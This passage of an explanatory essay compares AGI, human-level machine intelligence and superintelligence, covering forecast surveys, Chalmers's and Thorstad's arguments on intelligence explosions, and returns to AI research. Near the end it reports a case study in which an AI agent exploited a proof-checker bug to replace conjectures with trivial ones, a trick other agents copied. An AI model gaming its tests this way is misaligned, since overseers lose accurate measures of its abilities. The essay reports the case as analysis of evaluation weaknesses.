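Both forms ask for the same information. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 20 years should answer "20 years" to one question and "50 percent" to the other. In 2023, respondents who supplied the years gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2040, 17 years away, while those who supplied the probabilities gave it a 50 percent chance by 2057, 34 years away. AI Impacts gives the two groups equal weight, so its published date of 2047 falls between their forecasts.

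Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate. The answers may differ because the form with fixed years mentions a date half a century away, which makes distant dates seem more relevant. People may also be more willing to name a year for something so extraordinary than to give it a high probability.

The effect of wording makes surveys less reliable for estimating the date than for showing whether expectations have changed. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so researchers had moved their expectations earlier whichever form of the question we trust. Sarma and colleagues find similar shifts towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They estimate that framing can move a date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

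### How soon after HLMI would superintelligence come?

Müller and Bostrom also asked their respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and to estimate how soon machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10 percent chance within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty.

AI Impacts has asked a similar question in its surveys. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI, and a 60 percent chance after thirty years. The two-year figure had not changed since 2016.

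The similar answers are odd because the starting points differ. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI only equals a typical person in most professions, so it must improve a lot before it greatly surpasses everyone. AI Impacts' HLMI is better than human workers at every task, so it has less left to improve. AI Impacts' respondents should therefore have expected a faster transition, but they gave the same probability for two years and a lower one for thirty. Again, respondents don't seem to have paid much attention to the exact definition of HLMI.

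AI Impacts also asked about the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent in 2023 thought this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022.

### Metaculus and its checklists

Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can give a probability and revise it as news comes in. Its questions need resolution criteria, which are conditions precise enough for the site to decide later who was right. It has two prominent questions about general AI, and in both a single system must meet all four criteria:

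| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, who can send text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90 percent on sentences where common sense determines what a pronoun refers to | Average 90 percent on a broad set of academic and professional questions, with at least 75 percent in every subject |
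| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complex model car from instructions, given suitable robotic hardware |
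| Median forecast on 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

The criteria for the first general AI system are harder, and the model car adds a physical task, but neither list requires a machine to do a whole job. A system could meet every condition in the right-hand column and still be unable to manage a shop for a week, which would leave it far short of HLMI. This is a good reason for the Metaculus date to be ten years earlier than the 2042 date in AI Impacts' latest survey. The gap may also arise because the Metaculus forecasters are different people and could take account of another year and a half of progress.

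Precise criteria also make forecasts depend on whether anyone runs the tests, a problem that survey definitions avoid. Both questions ask when someone will devise, test and publicly announce such a system. A forecaster might believe that today's models could pass the tests for weakly general AI but choose a later date because nobody has run all of them on one system. One test uses a video game from 1984, and developers have little commercial reason to train a frontier model on it.

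*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the median forecast for the first general AI system fell from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026. The criteria changed over that period, since the set of programming problems appeared only in 2021. But a change in one criterion is unlikely to explain a thirty-year shift, especially since AI Impacts' respondents also gave earlier dates while the definition of HLMI stayed the same.

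### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports responses collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

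The institute's definition requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* occupation that is mainly non-physical. A system that was better than almost all lawyers, programmers and accountants, but only as good as an average therapist, would not qualify.

The dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. If we combine the two figures, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80 percent, or 40 percent. An unconditional 50 percent date would therefore be later than 2050. (This is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question need not have the median answer to the other.)

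The 80 percent refers to the chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the chance that it will exist. A comment under *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, describes how the institute corrected an earlier report after criticism for a similar confusion. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, which the original report presented as a 23 percent probability of the scenario. The expected share and the probability can be very different. If everyone knew that 23 of 100 panelists would choose the rapid scenario and the rest would not, the expected share would be 23 percent, but the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

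The institute's strict definition probably explains much of the difference between its late date and Metaculus's, but it explains the difference from AI Impacts less well. HLMI includes physical tasks, which the institute leaves out, and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better, so it looks at least as hard as beating the 90th percentile at desk work. Yet AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI at 2042, and they answered more than a year before the institute's experts gave 2050. Some of that difference must come from who was asked, how they were asked or what they believed about AI.

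### Disagreement that definitions leave unexplained

Sarma and colleagues likewise attribute much of the apparent disagreement across the field to differences in definition, and in whether forecasters have capability, deployment or social transformation in mind. But substantial disagreement remains when the definition and the information are the same. People with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

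Researchers given the same definition of AGI can still disagree widely about when it will arrive. The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) gives the definition they all received, under which AGI can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3 percent said AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years, and 3.9 percent thought nobody could ever build it.

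The poll was small, and part of the spread may still come from the wording, since "a wide range" could mean ten kinds of task or a thousand. But the researchers also disagreed about what AGI requires. Just over half (52.4 percent) thought it required a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 percent thought they might be. People who interpreted the definition the same way could still disagree about this, and it would make a large difference to their dates.

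Forecasts also seem to depend on respondents' backgrounds. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest. Respondents may not realise how much their forecasts differ. When AI Impacts asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10 percent said "a lot".

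Nobody can yet say which group forecasts best, because the main questions haven't resolved. Sarma and colleagues count this among the field's basic weaknesses. The narrower milestones in the AI Impacts surveys can be checked sooner. In 2023, respondents expected AI to need another 22 years before it could prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. If even a few of the hundreds of manuscripts that AI systems produced in 2026 meet that standard, the forecast was almost two decades too late.

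## What is superintelligence, and would human-level AI lead to it?

The typical respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought AI would probably be vastly better than humans within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Whether this forecast is right depends on what superintelligence requires and on how much each generation of machines could help build the next.

The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he uses the word for any intellect that far outperforms people in nearly every field they care about. It could be a computer program, an enhanced brain or a network, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom describes three forms it could take:

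- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation on a wide range of problems.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in roughly the way that people are smarter than other animals.

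Human-level AI would bring speed and collective superintelligence much closer, because anyone with enough computers could run it faster or make more copies. Neither change would make an individual mind cleverer. Speed doesn't help while a mind waits for a chemical reaction to finish, and extra copies help only if they can divide up the work or contribute different ideas. For example, if none of a thousand people can follow a proof, voting on each line won't help them follow it. Quality superintelligence requires a better design, and the argument for an intelligence explosion is mainly about where that design would come from. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two.

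### Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues set a more specific threshold. To count as artificial superintelligence, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in about a tenth of the time. It must meet this standard in virtually all domains.

The experts in this comparison may use only the technology of 2010. Without this limit, no machine could ever count as superintelligent, because the experts could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once help from a large group of people no longer improved its results. They decided against this partly because that standard might be much harder to meet, and because readers might wrongly conclude that people would have nothing left to do.

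Nobody can hire tens of thousands of experts for ten years to test a machine, so the definition is only a rough guide. That is enough because the report treats intelligence as a continuum. This idea comes from the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure by two of the report's co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. An agent's score is its average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. An ideal agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. No computer can compute AIXI exactly, so real machines can only approximate it.

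Nothing on this scale suggests that the human level is a natural stopping point. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off there, at least if we count groups of AI systems as well as single ones. Room above the human level doesn't guarantee that AI will reach it, but their report describes four ways this could happen.

The most familiar path is to keep scaling up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a rounded-down product of yearly gains from better chips (1.5 times), larger investments (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). If this continued for a decade, developers could run about ten billion copies of an AI for every copy they can run today. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than the first ones did, would amount to superintelligence, even if no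 single system was smarter than a person. The main uncertainty on this path is whether anyone can sustain the growth for long enough.

Researchers might also discover a new method that replaces today's way of training models. This path is the hardest to forecast because predicting a discovery in any detail nearly amounts to making it.

A group of AGIs might achieve what none could alone, as the staff of a research institute do. An AGI in charge of a company could talk to every employee directly, so the company would need fewer layers of management. But human groups also benefit from people who know different things and think differently. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical models could gain this way.

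The remaining path is recursive self-improvement. AI systems could write better code or design better chips for their successors, or produce better training data. AlphaZero, for example, learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself and training on the results. Groups of AI systems might also specialise, and use the resources this saved to grow and specialise further. These mechanisms could reinforce one another, but there is no historical record of such a process from which to forecast its speed.

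### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, because it would surpass every person at everything, including design. His argument needs another step, because a machine could be better than people at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself.

Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing step in *The Singularity*. If people designed the machine, then people can design machines like it. If the machine is a better designer than they are, it can design machines that they can't, including one better than itself.

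The step works only if better designs exist. A brilliant programmer can't write a noughts-and-crosses program that beats a perfect one, because a perfect player never loses. If general intelligence had a similar ceiling just above the human level, there might be little room to improve on the first ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the limit.

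He sets out the full argument using three levels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

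It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", which covers events that stop intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion allows for a much slower change than most people associate with the singularity.

Chalmers argues that there will be AI because the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Philosophers such as John Searle object that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because a machine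 that merely acted superintelligent would change the world just as much.

Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Brain simulation has the same weakness, because a more accurate simulation of an ordinary brain would still have ordinary intelligence. Machine learning looks extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

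Frontier models come from machine learning, which favours Chalmers's premise, but most learn largely from what people have written. Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible limit on this approach, which they call the abstraction barrier. A model trained on human concepts might become very good at recombining them but remain unable to form new ones from raw observation. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only pre-Newtonian scientific knowledge. They think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity.

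Their example is an intuition, not an experimental result, and it sets a harder task than Hassabis's Einstein Test, which lets the system use everything known by 1911. Millions of fast copies might together surpass human level even if each one faced the barrier. But if the barrier exists, developers could reach AI and find that their method doesn't extend to AI+.

### The step from AI+ to superintelligence

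Chalmers argues for the last premise by repeating Good's step. The first AI+ system, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator, so it can create a system, AI₂, that is more intelligent than anything its creator could create. By the same reasoning, AI₂ can create AI₃, and so on. If every machine uses this ability, the series eventually reaches superintelligence.

This works only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly. Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems", and calls this the proportionality thesis. Suppose each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last. After 49 generations, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as at the start. Now suppose the gains are 10 percent, then 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, halving each time. Every machine still builds a better one,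 but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only until machines reach superintelligence, and only for some type of machine that people can build. He supports it by noting that small differences in design ability can have large results. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important.

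He expects the later steps to be quick because the machines would run on much faster hardware than the brain. A related idea, the speed explosion, shows how strong this effect could be. If computer speed doubles after every two years of work by designers who themselves run on the computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The total time approaches four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop this before any speed became infinite. He also treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a mind that only got faster would not become AI++ in his sense, although it could be a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's.

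All of this assumes that intelligence is a single quantity. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that Bostrom and Kurzweil seem to rank all intelligent beings on one scale without discussing what intelligence is. The uneven abilities of frontier models make this a serious objection.

Chalmers has a good answer to part of it. He restates the argument in terms of any ability that helps a machine create successors with more of that ability. Programming might be one, since a better programmer could write a program that programs better still. Other abilities would then explode only if they improved along with programming. An explosion in programming might bring great advances in mathematics but few in persuading people or curing diseases. We would then get a runaway process without superintelligence in the broad sense meant by Bostrom and by Genewein and colleagues.

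Chalmers groups the things that might prevent a singularity into three kinds. Structural obstacles include a ceiling on intelligence and shrinking improvements. Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that grows explosively has little connection with the abilities people care about. Defeaters are cases where the capacity to build better machines exists but isn't used. A war might destroy the necessary industry, resources might run out, governments might ban the work, or the machines might decide that creating their own replacements was against their interests.

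Chalmers thought the process was most likely to stop because people were unwilling to continue it or acted to prevent it, though he considered this far from certain. When he discussed the question at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would probably not prevent AI, because another country might then build it first. Genewein and colleagues also list deliberate slowdown as a bottleneck and expect international competition to weaken it.

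### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence and that general intelligence is a meaningful idea. But he rejects the hypothesis that self-improving machines will then become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they surpass people by orders of magnitude and control humanity's future.

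Even ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for this. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. In a model of Bostrom's, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

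Thorstad considers such growth so unusual that we should expect it only on very strong evidence. This is reasonable for growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but less persuasive against a short burst, since there have been many in history, including the population growth that von Foerster took for a permanent law.

Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and each further catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by putting in far more labour and money. Thorstad argues that AI systems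 doing research would face the same difficulty, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

He also argues that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can get at most ten times faster. AI research might depend on many slow steps, such as building chip factories or generating electricity. Physical limits make some of these steps slower still. For example, the transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms wide, which leaves little room to shrink them.

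Finally, Thorstad points out that computer hardware has improved faster than machines' capabilities. The number of transistors on leading chips rose about 33-million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves.

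This last objection depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a player's rating rises in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Chalmers himself says that an argument that succeeds on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another. Thorstad challenges defenders to name a plausible measure on which performance grows exponentially. METR has since provided a candidate, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. But nobody has shown that this measure, or the Elo scale, is the right one for intelligence.

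Thorstad's criticism of the evidence for the proportionality thesis is more convincing. Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth generation of self-improving machines. The example also concerns skill at designing machines, whereas the thesis is about intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. And it isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything.

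He makes a similar complaint about Bostrom, who models the growth of machine intelligence as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Intelligence would explode if optimisation power stayed high and recalcitrance stayed low. Bostrom gives examples of how recalcitrance might fall, such as researchers who had just simulated their first brain, who could probably make a series of quick improvements to it, or a system that had read little, which could read a whole library. Thorstad accepts that both could happen but expects the gains to run out, as Bostrom partly concedes for brain simulation. The examples are evidence for bursts of progress rather than the continued progress that the hypothesis requires.

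### How quickly do the returns to research fall?

Thorstad shows that improvements tend to get harder to make, and Chalmers shows that better machines would be better at making them. A simple model shows which effect is stronger. Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, run on a fixed stock of computers, and work only on making their own software more efficient. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers.

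Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. To double efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But there are now twice as many researchers to do it, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

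If r is 2, each doubling needs about 1.41 times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers finish it in 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. If r is 1, the research needed and the number of researchers both double each time, so every doubling takes 12 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last and takes twice as long, so the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months and keep getting longer.

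| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to 32 times the efficiency | Time to 1,024 times | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 2.8 years | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4.0 years | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 5 years | 10 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 7.3 years | 25 years | Never |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 31 years | 1,023 years | Never |

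Research gets harder in every row of this table, including those that reach infinity. This is the strongest reply to Thorstad's argument about fishing. Falling productivity doesn't stop an explosion by itself, because the number of researchers also grows and may grow faster than productivity falls. The improvements human researchers make to keep Moore's law going do little to produce more human researchers, whereas AI researchers would multiply with each improvement they made.

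Genewein and colleagues illustrate how quickly they might multiply. Keeping up Moore's law takes about eighteen times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and it took decades to train and hire them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer could run eighteen times as many AI researchers at the same cost after slightly more than a year. (It would take somewhat longer without the part of that growth that comes from spending more on hardware.)

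Thorstad's own example also gives a surprisingly high value of r. Doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. If cumulative effort grew about as fast as yearly effort, r was roughly 5. Even in this best-known case of ideas becoming harder to find, returns were well above the level needed for an explosion, had the chips been able to do the research. They couldn't, and better chips also required new factories, which extra researchers can't replace.

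For AI software, r is harder to estimate. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three a year, so efficiency doubles roughly 1.6 times a year. Dividing this by the yearly doublings in cumulative research effort gives r, but the result depends on what counts as effort. If effort means researchers' work and it doubles every year, r is 1.6. If effort also includes the computing power for experiments, it may have grown much faster. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and if total effort grew at that rate, r would be only 0.8.

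These figures are illustrations, not measurements, but they show why the question is difficult to settle. Reasonable ways of counting research effort give values both above and below 1. The efficiency figure is also uncertain. Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate of about sixfold improvement a year, which would raise the two results to 2.6 and 1.3.

The model also assumes that r never changes, and Thorstad's distinction between local and sustained growth applies to that assumption. Researchers can measure r only over past progress. Suppose r is 2 for the first five doublings and then drops sharply as the easy discoveries run out. Efficiency would still rise 32-fold in under three years before progress slowed. That would not be the singularity Thorstad describes, but it could be enough to turn a large group of human-level systems into a collective superintelligence.

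But greater efficiency doesn't by itself make a model more intelligent. A developer who can run 32 times as many copies has more workers of the same quality. To get smarter ones, the developer has to use the saved compute to train a better model, and nobody knows how much smarter that model would be, which is Chalmers's correlation problem again. A software explosion is therefore more relevant to speed and collective superintelligence than to quality superintelligence.

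Two replies to critics such as Thorstad differ mainly in how much of the original hypothesis they defend. *Rebooting the singularity*, a forum post introducing a paper by Tom Davidson and a co-author, previews philosophical and empirical arguments for taking the hypothesis more seriously than many people recently have. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that AI systems could improve themselves enough in a short time to matter for safety. The returns model supports this more modest claim better than the extreme one, because a few quick doublings don't require r to stay above 1 indefinitely.

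### What would AI researchers have to wait for?

In the row where r is 2, doublings soon take days and then seconds. No real research project could work like that, because someone has to train and test each new system. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that models of recursive improvement should account for this generation time, the physical time one round of improvement takes. Progress can be faster than exponential while the rounds are getting shorter, but that phase probably ends when they can't get any shorter, which makes growth to infinity somewhat less likely.

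A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth but doesn't necessarily make growth slow. Suppose r is 2 in the model, but no doubling can take less than a month. The first eight doublings happen almost exactly as before and raise efficiency 256-fold in a little over three years. After that, efficiency doubles once a month, which is a factor of about 4,000 a year. This growth is exponential, with no mathematical singularity.

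Experiments are a more serious constraint. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a human researcher still has to wait for a training run to finish, and larger models often need larger runs. New chips also have to be manufactured. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect these delays to dampen self-improvement, especially where it depends on new hardware. A better researcher might need fewer experiments, but it is unclear how many fewer.

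They list seven possible bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence, each with something that might offset it:

| Bottleneck | Why progress might slow | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new material for training | Simulations, and data that AI systems generate themselves |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, and more efficient systems |
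| Current methods | Large neural networks can't reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with the help of AI |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | More numerous and more capable AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Models can't form new concepts | Large groups of AIs, or learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure improvement beyond the human level | AI systems that help to create tests |
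| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know which of these obstacles would merely slow progress and which would stop it. They are not very worried about research getting harder, because they find it hard to believe that millions of AI researchers would make almost no difference. They are also less worried about the shortage of data than many researchers once were, because developers can use computing power to produce more data. But some of the remedies assume that AI can already do useful research, so they can't help if progress stops before then.

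The bottlenecks also don't affect every path equally. If money for new data centres ran out, scaling would slow immediately, but a better algorithm that needed less computing power might still appear. Anyone arguing that AGI would not lead to superintelligence has to explain why all four paths fail, while those who predict a rapid explosion have to show that the recursive path avoids every bottleneck that could slow it.

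### How much AI research does AI already do?

AI systems already help to improve AI. They search for better network designs, tune the settings used in training, write research code and help design chips. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to guide a search through possible programs, has improved chip circuits and found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. Models may also be improving their successors through data, when developers train a new model on an older one's best answers.

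Genewein and colleagues call these examples weak forms of recursive improvement because people still direct the work. The examples show that the loop exists, but not that it is strong enough for progress to speed up from one round to the next. They could occur whichever row of the returns table describes AI research.

The share of research that AI does can also make progress seem faster than it is. Suppose AI instantly does a quarter of the work on a project. The other three quarters take as long as before, so the project finishes 1.33 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace. Researchers might also use AI to try ideas they would otherwise have skipped, so the benefit could be larger. To detect an explosion, observers therefore need to measure the pace of progress as well as the amount of automated work. Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking both,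 and hope that researchers will eventually be able to predict from early data where self-improvement would level off.

Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study that provides some evidence on the evaluation bottleneck. A group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference, where an automated checker judged the proofs. When the problems became too difficult, one agent found a bug that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

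The agents' scores rose, but their mathematics did not improve. If a self-improvement loop used a faulty test like this one to select its next generation, it could produce systems that are better at exploiting the test but no better at research. People can often catch such mistakes while they still understand the work. If AI surpassed human level, people would need help from other AI systems to catch them, and would also need a way to check those systems.

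## Do these names describe one threshold or several?

We can test whether two terms name the same threshold by asking whether AI could reach one without the other. Human-level AI might become superintelligent within months, or it might stall, so AGI and superintelligence could arrive almost together or decades apart.

With four terms, there are twelve ways to have one without another (AGI without HLMI, HLMI without AGI, and so on). If "singularity" means either an intelligence explosion or Kurzweil's transformation of human life, the definitions rule out only superintelligence without AGI, because a system that far exceeds people in virtually all domains also matches the median person on most cognitive tasks.

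HLMI could exist without AGI, because AI Impacts' definition of HLMI refers to "machines" in the plural. Ten thousand specialist machines that covered every task between them would satisfy it, although none of them would be an AGI. A single machine that could do every task would also be an AGI, since it could do most cognitive tasks.

### Four imagined cases

Suppose a company builds a system that works as well as a good professional in almost every desk job, but ten years later the newest version is no better and costs just as much to run. This is AGI in Genewein and colleagues' sense, but not HLMI, because it can't do manual work. If computing kept getting cheaper instead, the company could run billions of fast copies, which Genewein and colleagues think would amount to superintelligence.

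A second company builds a system that does everything its own AI researchers do, from proposing experiments to writing up the results, but can't teach a class, negotiate a lease or read an X-ray. It can't do most cognitive tasks, so it isn't an AGI. It could still start an intelligence explosion if the returns to research were high enough. The system might soon design a successor that could teach and negotiate, but the explosion would then have begun before AGI arrived. The successor could also take years to develop if it needed data that people can collect only in classrooms and hospitals.

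In another country, a government reaches superintelligence after decades of steady progress, without an intelligence explosion. It keeps the system in a guarded building and lets a dozen officials ask it about physics. Each hour of use costs a million dollars, so human workers remain cheaper and the system falls short of HLMI. Life outside the building goes on as before. Many people doubt that anyone could keep such a system confined for long, but that is a prediction about security and doesn't follow from the definition of superintelligence.

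Finally, suppose thousands of specialist programs take over most paid work. One drives lorries, another audits accounts, and none can do another's job. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* describes a similar case, in which chief executives leave many of their decisions to a range of AI systems with narrow skills. Human life would change enough to satisfy Kurzweil's wording, but none of the programs would be an AGI in Genewein and colleagues' sense. Together they would arguably count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "systems" in the plural and doesn't require any one of them to do all the work.

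| Case | AGI | HLMI | Superintelligence | Intelligence explosion | Transformation of human life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level system that stops improving | Yes | No | No | No | Depends on how people use it |
| System that automates AI research but few other jobs | No | No | No | Yes, if returns are high enough | Not yet |
| Superintelligence kept from wide use | Yes | No, at that price | Yes | No | No |
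| Many narrow systems that do most paid work | No, except perhaps under the charter | No, because some tasks remain | No | No | Yes |

No two terms have the same verdicts across the four cases, so their meanings differ. None of the cases reaches HLMI, but the last would if the specialists also did every remaining task for less than people charge.

### The best case for a single threshold

Terms can differ in meaning and still apply at the same moment. "Boiling" doesn't mean "at 100 degrees", and water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain, but a cook at sea level can treat the two as one event. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI, superintelligence and the singularity are one threshold could accept every verdict in the table and still argue that the cases it describes are possible but won't happen.

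Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* describes the usual story, in which machines are inferior to people for a long time, match them briefly, and then surpass them almost at once. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman has said AI is already beginning to slip past human-level AGI towards superintelligence.

The argument for a single threshold starts from the uneven abilities of AI systems, which already surpass people at some tasks and fail at others. By the time a system matches people at the tasks where they have the greatest advantage, it will have been better than them at everything else for years, so it will never be merely human-level. If it can also improve itself quickly, the remaining gaps will close too soon for it to matter which threshold came first.

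An example shows how much each part of the argument contributes. Suppose there are ten cognitive faculties, and a machine passes the human median on a new one each year from year 1 to year 10. On each faculty, it takes another five years to get far beyond the best human.

- If AGI means reaching the median on most faculties, it arrives in year 6.
- If AGI means reaching the median on all ten, it arrives in year 10, when the machine is already far beyond people on five of them.
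- Superintelligence on all ten faculties arrives in year 15.

Suppose instead that all ten faculties reach the median together in year 10. Both versions of AGI arrive that year, and superintelligence still arrives in year 15. So uneven progress doesn't shorten the wait between the stricter version of AGI and superintelligence. It separates the two versions of AGI by four years, and it makes the machine already superhuman in some ways when the wait begins.

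The argument therefore depends mainly on how fast machines improve. If the machine is superhuman at AI research, it might cut the last five years to a few months. AGI in the stricter sense and superintelligence would then be one event for most practical purposes, though AGI in the looser sense would still have come years earlier. But nobody knows whether returns to AI research are high enough for this. Even if they are, rapid improvement wouldn't by itself make people adopt the machines quickly, so the transformation of human life could come much later.

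### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for several

In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay published in AI as Normal Technology in May 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AGI is a decisive moment. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which made sense as a milestone for the Manhattan Project because an explosion is impossible to miss and the bomb's use immediately affected the war. They expect neither to be true of AGI. They argue that if a company declared that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans.

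They find a flaw in every way of defining the term:

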